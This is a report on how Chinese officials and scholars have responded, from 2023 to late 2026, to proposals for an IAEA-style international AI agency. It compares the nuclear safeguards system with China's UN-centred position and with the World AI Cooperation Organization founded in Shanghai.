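# Chinese official and expert responses to proposals for an IAEA-style AI agency

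## The nuclear-style agency proposals of 2023 and what they asked of states

An "IAEA for AI" is a proposed international body that would inspect, audit or set binding safety standards for the most advanced artificial intelligence systems. It is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organisation that promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that nuclear material is not used in weapons. Company leaders, scholars and the UN Secretary-General have proposed versions of the idea since 2023. None of these would have much effect without China, whose companies build some of the most capable AI outside the United States. Chinese officials have responded that any such institution belongs under the United Nations. Several Chinese scholars reject the comparison with nuclear technology or see it as a way to hold back China's technology, while some leading Chinese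 scientists want international oversight. In July 2026, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, was established in Shanghai.

### How the IAEA works

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly, and the agency was founded in 1957. Under its central bargain, countries with nuclear know-how help others with research, training and power generation, and recipients accept checks that none of this help feeds a weapons programme. The IAEA Statute makes the agency responsible for both promotion and control. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Röhrlich describes the speech as also an attempt to legitimise a risky technology and shape the emerging world order.

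The IAEA verifies what states declare about their nuclear material through accounting, monitoring and inspections, which are together called safeguards. Joining the agency does not by itself subject a country to safeguards. Under the IAEA Statute, they apply when the agency provides assistance or a state requests them, so a member that did not receive assistance or request safeguards could in principle never be inspected. The general duty to accept inspections comes from a separate treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

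Each IAEA member has one vote in the General Conference, but most of the power lies with a smaller Board of Governors. The outgoing Board names the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from each region not represented among the ten. The General Conference elects another 22 by regional quota. The most technologically advanced states therefore always have seats, but they have no veto, because the Board normally decides by simple majority except on budget matters.

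The Board matters most when a state breaks its undertakings. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes the procedure in Article XII.C of the Statute. Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the case to the UN Security Council. The IAEA (2026) used this article against Iran in a Board document that records Iran's failure to explain undeclared nuclear material as non-compliance and expresses regret that a year had passed without a remedy.

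The IAEA can suspend a member's privileges, but it must leave sanctions to the Security Council, where China and the other four permanent members each hold a veto. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, traces the earlier Iranian case. The IAEA reported Iran to the Council, which turned to sanctions. These led to negotiations and a deal that took effect in 2016, but the United States withdrew in 2018. Throughout, the great powers decided how to act on the facts that inspectors supplied.

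The IAEA is only loosely tied to the United Nations. It has its own treaty, budget and membership, which is open to states whether or not they belong to the UN, and its staff may not take instructions from outside the agency. It reports every year to the General Assembly and, when necessary, to the Security Council. Asking for an AI agency "like the IAEA" is therefore not quite the same as asking for one "under the UN", though speakers often treat the two as the same request.

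### The NPT's two classes of state

The NPT dates from 1968 and took effect in 1970. Liou, in *Legally bound*, counts 191 parties. Five are nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the other 186 have promised not to acquire the weapons. The treaty obliges those 186 to accept inspection of all their nuclear material and puts no such duty on the five. The difference shows in the paperwork:

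- A comprehensive safeguards agreement obliges a state to declare all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, and obliges the IAEA to verify that none of it goes into explosives. In September 2022, 181 states had one in force.
- A voluntary-offer agreement leaves the first choice with the state, which lists the facilities it is willing to open; the IAEA then picks from the list. Only the five nuclear-weapon states have these.
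- The Additional Protocol is a supplement that gives inspectors short-notice access to any building on a nuclear site, access to related research that involves no nuclear material, and the right to take environmental samples. Under IAEA rules a state with a comprehensive agreement must take the protocol whole or not at all, while a state with a voluntary offer may accept only the parts it likes.

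The NPT is an awkward model for AI because it puts the heaviest inspection on countries without nuclear weapons and the lightest on those that have them. An agency for frontier AI would have to do nearly the opposite, since the systems of most concern are in the leading countries' data centres. China's own nuclear safeguards agreement is a voluntary offer, so its direct experience is of the lighter inspection. The treaty's division of countries could also make Beijing uneasy. If an AI version separated countries that may build the strongest systems from those that may not, China would want to know which group it was in and who had decided.

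### The proposals of May to July 2023

The idea reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. According to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023), he proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences. Senator Dick Durbin asked what use an American agency would be against AI from abroad. Gary Marcus, a professor and fellow witness, said that he wanted an international agency but that the diplomacy was beyond his expertise.

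Altman was more confident. "We've done it before with the IAEA," he said, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. He thought the United States should act first and then set standards that other countries "would need to collaborate with". He cited the chip supply chain, the small number of competitive AI processors, and American power over the companies concerned as sources of leverage. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) also asked legislators to consider licensing on a global scale and some form of intergovernmental oversight. In the same statement, he committed OpenAI to helping maintain US leadership in AI and called it essential to develop the technology with democratic values in mind, language in which a reader in Beijing could easily see rivalry.

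Six days later, OpenAI published the fullest version, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, by which they meant future systems far more capable than even human-level general AI. Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test them against safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deployed them and how it secured them. Tracking computing power and energy use would help make this practical. They also suggested a collective cap on how fast frontier capability could grow each year, backed by the new organisation.

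The proposed agency would not license or audit models below the threshold, and it would let each country decide what an AI may say. Leaving content to each country removes one likely dispute with China, whose government would be unlikely to let a foreign body make those decisions. Companies could begin by adopting parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could follow.

Applying inspections to "any effort" above the threshold leaves no room for a privileged class like the nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so American and Chinese laboratories would both be inspected. But the post is short, and it does not address who would vote, what would happen to a state that refused, or whether Washington would sign.

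On 12 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he would be "favourable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He added that only member states, not his Secretariat, could create it (Creamer Media, *UN chief Guterres backs proposal to form watchdog to monitor AI*, 2023). On 18 July, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity (Guterres, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He offered the IAEA as one of three possible models, alongside the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments.

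In the same speech he gave reasons to doubt the nuclear model. He said that powerful AI models were already available to the public, and that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can be moved around the world with little trace. Private companies also lead in AI to an extent seen in few other strategic technologies. He began modestly, with an advisory board that would report on the options by the end of the year.

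Altman's emphasis later shifted. Fortune (2025) reported that when he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". By then, scholars were discussing the agency idea independently of him.

### What an AI agency would actually do

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" may have any of at least five roles in mind for the agency, and some would require states to give up far more sovereignty than others.

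| Job | What a state would have to accept | Nearest existing model | Who raised it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Outsiders examine AI systems, audit developers and perhaps track computing power | IAEA safeguards | OpenAI; Guterres, as "monitoring" that states would agree on |
| Standards | Common safety requirements and tests for advanced models | IAEA safety standards; civil aviation rules | OpenAI; Altman |
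| Licensing | An international body can refuse or withdraw permission for a model | National regulators of nuclear power or medicines | Altman |
| Sharing of benefits | Very little, unless it is a leading state that must share | IAEA technical assistance | Guterres |
| Scientific advice | Very little; it supplies experts and data | IPCC | Guterres |

OpenAI's and Guterres's plans have less in common than their shared label suggests. OpenAI wanted the agency to do the intrusive jobs and focus on existential risk. Its post offers nothing like the technical assistance that persuaded poorer countries to accept the nuclear bargain. Guterres put the benefits first. A government could therefore sincerely welcome "an agency like the IAEA" while having only the last two rows of the table in mind.

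Altman wanted an agency with the power to license, which the IAEA lacks. The IAEA's Statute does not let it license national reactors, and its safety standards bind only its own operations and those it assists, unless a state asks for them to apply more widely.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) developed the idea in more detail and added the missing offer of access to AI. Governments would regulate their own companies, while an International AI Agency would check and harmonise their rules, monitor compliance with safeguards and spread access to the technology. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", Belfield's equivalent of the NPT, a country without a certified regulatory regime could not import the most advanced chips, which gives states a concrete reason to join. The agreement builds on the export controls that already restrict which chips China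 can buy, and Belfield pairs it with a joint AI project between the United States and its allies.

### Western criticism of the model

Western specialists quickly raised many of the objections. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, argued in June 2023 that there was as yet no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the danger of the bomb clear. They added that a bomb needs special materials, which leave traces that inspectors can measure, while AI is general-purpose software that copies easily, especially when developers release it openly. They preferred staged product approval, like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, and an international body closer to the IPCC. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and repeatedly found the same objections,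 along with concerns about the speed of AI development, the influence of private companies and the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement. Wasil illustrates the enforcement problem with Syria's chemical weapons, where the inspecting body found a violation but Russia's support for Syria kept the Security Council from adopting stricter measures. Another objection concerns fairness. Hatz describes how the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, on one reading because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement US dominance.

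One response to the technical objection is to inspect hardware rather than software. This looks like a partial substitute for safeguards, and how well it works depends on how AI develops. Belfield points out that training a frontier model takes huge, visible facilities, and that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each nuclear good under international export control. He concedes that the case weakens if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduce the need for such facilities. Chips are also harder to detect than radioactive material, and a trained model that anyone can download has no nuclear equivalent.

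Röhrlich argues that nuclear technology, like AI, never had a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. States negotiated one, and they adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. If the same is true of AI, its technical similarity to uranium matters less than what the main powers are willing to sign.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported Guterres's June remarks within two days in *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). Chinese responses since then have come from diplomats, international relations scholars and AI scientists. The diplomats state the government's position at the UN and elsewhere, the scholars have argued over the nuclear comparison, and some of the scientists sign joint appeals with Western colleagues. China's technology and security agencies have said less in public, but inspectors would need their consent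 to enter a Chinese data centre.

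## The official position that any AI institution should sit under the United Nations

China's diplomats first responded to the agency idea at the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), on 18 July, where Secretary-General Guterres presented it. Guterres listed possible models and argued that AI needs global standards, which made the UN the "ideal place" to govern it. He also argued that the new body should run whatever monitoring states agreed on. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, spoke later in the meeting, after two expert briefings, one of them by the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi.

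### Zhang Jun's statement of July 2023

Zhang thanked Guterres and said that many of his proposals "deserve our study", according to AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), an unofficial copy of the speech in an online archive of AI policy documents. He did not respond more directly to the suggestion of an agency.

He was much more definite about the danger. He said the effects of AI might exceed what people can understand, and that without ethical rules it could become "a runaway wild horse". He said states should test systems over their whole life cycle and make sure that people can "press the stop button at critical moments". He also asked leading companies to avoid developing or using technologies that might have serious negative consequences.

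Most of this would fit in OpenAI's post on superintelligence, published two months earlier, but Zhang differed from OpenAI over who should do the work. He left most of it to national governments, each of which should build a system suited to its own conditions, stage of development and culture. Internationally, he wanted guiding principles, ways to warn of risks and respond to them, and a "central coordinating role" for the UN. He did not mention inspection, and he came closest to proposing an institution when he cited a Chinese concept paper from that February, in which Beijing offered to promote an international mechanism open to all countries.

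Much of the rest of the speech was about access. Zhang accused "a certain developed country", plainly the United States, of building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing the technological development of others, and said developing countries should have a larger say and an equal share of the benefits. Zhang was demanding both that people keep dangerous systems under control and that no group of rich countries use the danger as a reason to restrict access to the technology. Chinese officials have repeated both demands ever since, and they present the UN as the way to meet them.

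### What the Global AI Governance Initiative allows and omits

Three months later, in October 2023, Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), which is still the basis of the official position. In its last sentence, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". This went further than Zhang, who had asked for principles. Two years later, China submitted the Initiative to a panel of a UN commission on science and technology in Geneva (China, 2025).

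The sentence expresses China's support for discussions within the UN framework but leaves open where the resulting institution would sit. Even the IAEA, which has loose ties to the UN, would meet this condition, because it began with a proposal to the General Assembly. The institution's stated role, coordinating efforts on "major issues" of AI development, security and governance, is even vaguer and could mean anything from an inspectorate to an annual conference.

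The sentence comes at the end of eleven recommendations, and the other ten matter as much for what an agency could do.

| Feature of the nuclear system | Closest wording in the Initiative | Consequence for an AI agency |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | Help for developing countries, shared knowledge, open-source release | Fits well |
| Safety standards | Norms and standards "based on broad consensus" | Fits, if nearly everyone agrees |
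| Accounting and monitoring | Tests by risk level; AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced" | Fits, but with no named tester |
| Inspectors on site | None | Neither offered nor excluded |
| Reports of breaches, then sanctions | None | Neither offered nor excluded |
| Majority votes on the Board | "Consensus-based decision-making" | Harder |
| Different duties for different classes of state | "Equal rules for all countries" | Close to impossible |

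The recommendation on testing is the most promising for anyone who wants an inspecting agency. China proposes a testing and assessment system based on risk levels, with different management for different tiers and categories of AI. OpenAI's threshold reflects the same idea, that the most dangerous systems need the strictest treatment. But China does not specify whether a national regulator or an international team would do the reviewing, monitoring and tracing. If national regulators did it, an international agency might still audit them, as in Belfield's design, but it would then depend heavily on what Chinese officials chose to show it.

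In the sovereignty recommendation, China mainly asks companies and states that supply AI abroad to obey the laws of the customer's country, and opposes the use of AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' politics. This has little to do with inspection. China's request in the ninth recommendation for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries" is a more serious obstacle, because any government that disliked a common safety threshold could quote it.

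The ninth recommendation also includes the principle of deciding by consensus. In UN practice, consensus normally means that no member formally objects. Under a strict consensus rule, a state accused of breaking its commitments could block the finding by itself, which it cannot do on the IAEA's Board. China also uses the looser phrase "broad consensus" in the text, which might allow a decision despite one or two objections.

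The principle that all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system, rules out dividing states into two classes as the NPT does. It would still allow inspections, and Beijing could not easily call them discriminatory if every developer above a certain threshold had to admit inspectors, including American laboratories. OpenAI's other idea, a yearly cap on the growth of frontier capability, would be easier to object to, because a country that was behind when the cap began could argue that the leaders had used their right to develop and were now limiting everyone else's.

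Two further passages in the Initiative would weaken the tools that Western authors have in mind. China opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", an objection to the chip controls that Altman counted as leverage and that Belfield would turn into a treaty. The word "unilateral" may leave room for controls that all the main powers adopt together. China also wants AI technology available to the public on open-source terms. That helps poorer countries, but inspecting data centres would not control a model that anyone can download and run, and the Initiative does not explain how to reconcile open release with keeping AI "always" under human control.

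China asks for "a gradual approach". This is sensible advice for an institution meant to coordinate research and training, but one meant to catch a dangerous system before its developer finishes building it could be useless if it moves too slowly.

### From Davos to the Security Council debate of September 2026

Since 2023, Chinese leaders' warnings about AI have become sharper and have come from more senior officials. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, collects many of them in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI chose the quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are more encouraging than a representative sample would be.

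Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. He offered to work on "robust rules" with all countries and the relevant international organisations, with the UN at the core. His offer went further than Zhang's guiding principles, and he blamed the race between states, whereas Zhang had mostly blamed one state. He still did not describe what would enforce the rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang asked for a global framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible", which does not fit well with the gradual approach of 2023.

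Xi addressed the subject at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In MIRI's extracts, he wanted states to "forestall loss of control" as AI advanced at a "staggering speed", through laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning, and emergency response systems. Either an international agency or national ministries could do several of these jobs, and it is unclear from the extracts which he meant. He too wanted a global framework by consensus.

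In August, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, gave an official reading of the speech's main points to an audience in Xi'an that included the UN's Deputy Secretary-General. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026) mentioned models that reportedly could attack critical infrastructure and told countries to "face squarely" the risks. As China's own measures against these risks, he listed domestic rules, including an AI safety framework and faster law-making. For the UN, he spoke of universally accepted rules, "coordination mechanisms", and equal participation, decision-making and benefits. In his account, then, China handles the danger at home through its own laws, while the UN's role is mainly to agree on rules and prevent anyone from monopolising the technology.

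The foreign ministry applied the same division on 15 September 2026, when a journalist asked about calls from American technology leaders to slow AI development. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun agreed that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He cited a new version of China's safety framework, published the day before, and repeated that the UN should be the "main channel" for global governance. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports neither support for a slowdown nor opposition to one. Guo also said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, which is hard to dispute and lets Beijing avoid answering the American companies' proposal on their terms.

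Eight days later the Security Council held an open meeting on AI and international security, with several leading AI executives present. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, ruled out an international regulator. He said that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structures", and that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that he had told the Council a year earlier, in September 2025, that Washington rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" of AI.

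In the published accounts, Fu Cong, who had succeeded Zhang as ambassador, focused on access rather than pressing for the UN institution that China says it supports. He attacked "certain major Powers" for seeking to keep their lead through monopoly and warned that rival technical blocs would produce incompatible systems, which would endanger security. He also said technology companies should accept legal regulation and public oversight, but national governments can provide both. On military AI, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026), he urged states to avoid an arms race and leave final decisions to humans.

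Fu also said that every state has the right to choose AI technologies, products and services based on its own needs and market principles, according to *Китай призова за развитие на изкуствения интелект в полза на човечеството* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. He was presumably referring to American pressure on other countries to avoid Chinese products. But an international licensing agency that could withdraw permission for a model, as Altman wanted, would also limit that right, whoever ran it.

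The position did not change during the autumn. At a Council debate on maritime security at the end of October, Fu again backed the UN's role and warned of cyberattacks and of people losing control of autonomous systems, according to the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad's *الصين تحذر من مخاطر إساءة استخدام التقنيات الناشئة على الأمن البحري*. The latest statement found, probably from November, is in Sada El-Balad's *الصين*, an undated report of a debate on settling disputes in a time of rapid technological change. In that debate, Fu described the UN as the main channel for governing technology in general and cautioned against stretching the concept of national security too far.

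### No official comment on the IAEA model by name

Chinese officials have had many opportunities to comment on an "IAEA for AI", but searches in Chinese and English found no public statement in which an official accepts or rejects the model by name. Guterres endorsed the idea on Monday 12 June 2023, yet neither journalists nor officials raised AI the next day in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on June 13, 2023* (2023). Nobody raised it in the ministry's *Regular Press Conference on June 14, 2023* or *Regular Press Conference on June 15, 2023* either, or in spokesperson Mao Ning's *Regular Press Conference on July 19, 2023*, the day after the Council meeting. A comment may exist somewhere less visible, but the government probably has not tried to publicise a view of the model.

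On 13 June, the day after Guterres's remark, spokesperson Wang Wenbin did discuss the IAEA, but in connection with Japan's plan to discharge treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. He said Japan could not use the agency's forthcoming report as a "shield", because the IAEA team had a limited mandate and could not assess alternatives to discharge. He also demanded that Japan accept "rigorous international oversight".

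Unfamiliarity cannot explain the silence. The foreign ministry publishes its AI position papers on its Department of Arms Control's *Artificial Intelligence Issues* page, alongside the pages on nuclear weapons and non-proliferation. *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, a paper on military AI that China sent the UN in April 2025, uses some of the same vocabulary. It recommends measures to reduce the risk of proliferation without hindering innovation and "peaceful use", a pairing close to the bargain behind the IAEA.

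Fu linked AI and non-proliferation again in March 2026, at a Council briefing on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026) reports that he upheld the NPT and said AI needed a global framework because it could help people spread such weapons. He did not propose safeguards on AI itself, and he opposed export controls and sanctions imposed in the name of non-proliferation.

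Chinese officials may have left the IAEA out for several reasons. Naming it would raise the subject of inspection, which the Initiative avoids, and the NPT's division between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states, which China could not easily defend to developing countries. Rejecting it as a model would put Beijing at odds with Guterres, who favoured the idea, and Beijing likes to be seen on his side. Referring to "the UN framework" lets officials avoid doing either. These reasons are inferred, and the officials' silence should not be read as a refusal.

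### Why Beijing prefers the UN

The official argument deserves to be taken seriously. Sun calls the UN the most universal, representative and authoritative international organisation. A safety rule written by a dozen rich countries would not bind the rest, so a developer or government that found it inconvenient could work elsewhere. Countries also have little reason to follow rules that others made for them. China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024) quotes Fu telling the Council in December 2024 that AI is not a pie for a small group to divide, and that a small number of countries should not settle how the world governs it. Guterres, who has no stake in Chinese industry, makes much the same case.

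Beijing also benefits from the UN's voting rules. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries have a large majority, and China has worked hard for their support. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (September 2025) summarised the offer as "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits". Sun credits China with promoting a General Assembly resolution on helping countries to build AI capacity, which passed by consensus. China also runs training through a "Group of Friends" at the UN. By May 2026 the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, with nearly 200 representatives of member states attending, according to Xinhua's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends*. A government that receives training from China and hears that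 others want to restrict the technology has some reason to vote with Beijing.

Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, but this matters less for binding decisions because the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. If an AI agency followed the IAEA's procedure and referred breaches to the Security Council, its inspectors could embarrass China, but China could veto any sanctions. The United States could likewise veto sanctions against itself, and either country could use its veto to protect a friendly state. The veto is in obvious tension with "equal decision-making", but Chinese officials do not dwell on this.

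China's Security Council veto would not stop an agency with its own treaty from suspending members or publishing findings by majority vote, as the IAEA does, even if the agency had close ties to the UN. That may be why the consensus principle matters so much in the Initiative. If an AI agency chose its board the way the IAEA does, China would surely have a seat but could not block a decision.

China also takes part in AI governance outside the UN. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British-hosted summit in November 2023, and it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization through a separate agreement. The phrase "main channel" leaves room for other channels. Officials object when a group that excludes China makes rules for everyone, and they object less when China is a founder or at least a participant.

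### Is a UN-only position a way to delay?

A critic can make the accusation largely from China's own texts. Beijing supports discussions, but wants them to proceed gradually and decisions to be made by consensus, which would allow any determined government to stall. None of its statements from 2023 to 2026 includes a draft statute, budget or deadline for an institution. Washington has twice told the Security Council that it will not accept a global regulator, so China can keep supporting one in principle without having to give it access to Chinese data centres.

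A milder charge is that China keeps its language vague on purpose. In *Framing AI at the UN*, a study published by the University of Łódź in Poland, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) find that the central feature of China's AI diplomacy at the UN in 2024 and 2025 was "the deliberate use of normative ambiguity". Broad principles help a country build a coalition, because governments that would disagree about an inspectorate can all vote for fairness. Such vagueness is ordinary at the UN and does not prove bad faith, but nobody can hold China to a commitment it has not spelled out.

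Beijing can fairly answer the broad accusation that it only wants to keep the UN from doing anything. It backed both of the AI bodies the UN has created, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and it paid for three workshops. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, called the creation of the two bodies "a significant step forward". Chinese leaders have also begun to ask for speed. Li did so in 2025, and Sun says Xi asked in 2026 for a framework "at an early date". Dropping the UN would not necessarily be faster, either. An agency that a group of American allies set up without China might start work sooner, but it would have no access to Chinese laboratories, which are among the main ones it would need to see.

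The AI bodies that China has supported advise governments, host discussions and train officials. None of them can examine a company's model or enter a building, and Chinese diplomats have not publicly asked for one that could. This is more telling given the American refusal, because China could have proposed UN inspectors with equal access to American and Chinese data centres at little risk. The proposal would have embarrassed Washington and would almost certainly have failed, so China would not have had to reveal any secrets. Beijing may have worried that a future American administration would accept. It may also have wanted to avoid alarming developing countries, many of which are more interested in access to AI than in controls on it.

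## The World AI Cooperation Organization compared with the IAEA

The Chinese government was founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai while its diplomats were asking for an AI institution under the UN. By November 2026, 38 countries had signed WAICO's founding treaty. Published summaries of the treaty cover its aims and its plans for sharing AI technology, but do not mention inspection.

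### Li Qiang's proposal and the Action Plan of July 2025

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), it was part of an effort to make AI development and governance "open, inclusive and equitable". Li named the organisation, stated its purpose and offered Shanghai as the host city, but did not describe its design.

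On the same day, the conference published the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025). The plan does not mention WAICO, so it shows what China wanted from international cooperation in general and should not be read as a draft of WAICO's mandate. Most of the points concern growth and access. China wants more data centres and clean power, open-source software, shared data sets, and AI in farming, schools and hospitals. It also asks the leading AI countries to help poorer ones through joint laboratories and training.

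In the tenth point, on safety, China calls for timely risk assessments, a "widely recognized safety governance framework", a system for testing AI, shared information about threats, and emergency response. It would "explore" stricter treatment for riskier systems and ways to trace misused AI services. Like the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, the point does not specify who would do the testing.

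The twelfth point, on helping developing countries, comes closest to checking another country's conduct. In a list that also includes events to match AI suppliers with customers, China suggests "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Under mutual recognition, one country tests a system and others accept the result without repeating the test. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, go and check for themselves whether a state's declaration is true. Still, a serious mutual recognition scheme would require some openness about methods, because a government would be foolish to accept foreign test results without knowing how the tests were done.

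China leaves technical standards largely to existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and the International Organization for Standardization. It also wants "non-sensitive" technology to flow freely between open-source projects. Presumably each government would decide for itself what is sensitive.

### The signing and the members

For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join. In June 2026, Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) relayed a Xinhua report that China was speeding up preparations and welcomed all parties. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement establishing the organization for China on 16 July, the day before the 2026 conference opened. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World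 Artificial* (2026) records that Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

China was one of the 29 signatories, though the ministry did not make this clear when it gave the number. Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, reports that Russia, China and 27 other countries signed. A full list appears in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. The site is better known for covering cars, but its list matches better sources where they overlap. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on Reuters, counts ten African and twelve Asian members, and the list has the same numbers if China is counted as Asian. The list also includes the six post-Soviet members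 named in RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional body for communications.

Eight more countries signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives Signing the* (2026).

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
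| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

That makes 37. The Chinese foreign ministry gave the total as 38 in November, and the identity of the last country is unclear.

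The 37 countries do not include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia or any member of the European Union. India's absence is more awkward for Beijing, which would struggle to speak for the developing world without its most populous country, particularly one that already works with China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa in the BRICS group. But Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya are among the 37, and they are not Chinese client states, so they evidently saw some benefit in taking part.

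WAICO's membership seriously limits its usefulness for controlling the most advanced AI. China is the only one of the 37 members with companies that compete at the frontier. If WAICO inspected laboratories, it would inspect mostly Chinese ones while their American rivals went uninspected, and Beijing would have no reason to agree to that.

### What the founding agreement settles

According to the foreign ministry's summary, the agreement makes WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization" headquartered in Shanghai. It is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, promote "international cooperation and global governance", and keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the same aims in nearly the same words.

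Neither account describes the organisation's governing bodies, voting rules, budget, or procedures for joining and leaving. Those terms would show how much power China has inside it. A council in which each member has one vote would let 37 other governments outvote China, while a consensus rule, which China favours for AI governance generally, would give every member a veto. If China paid most of the budget, it would have influence under either rule. The treaty probably settles at least some of this. Russia's foreign ministry has published it, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian business site Klerk.ru, but the article does not report those terms either.

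Klerk.ru reports that the Chinese government is the depositary of WAICO's treaty, which means it keeps the original and receives notice when other states ratify it. This is weak grounds for criticism, because the role is clerical and the United States holds it for the IAEA's Statute. WAICO's location matters more. It is based in China, one of the two leading AI powers, while the IAEA is based in Vienna, the capital of a neutral country with no nuclear weapons.

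After the signing, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision that Xinhua published the same day. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first to ratify. Yicai's *外交部* (2026) reports that he still spoke of advancing the organisation's setup, and said China would push for it to begin operating in practice, with a focus on cooperation and training for the Global South. Russia's government accepted the agreement in a decree published on 18 November and instructed its foreign ministry to notify Beijing. Searches found no other ratifications up to December 2026, and no announcement of a director or staff.

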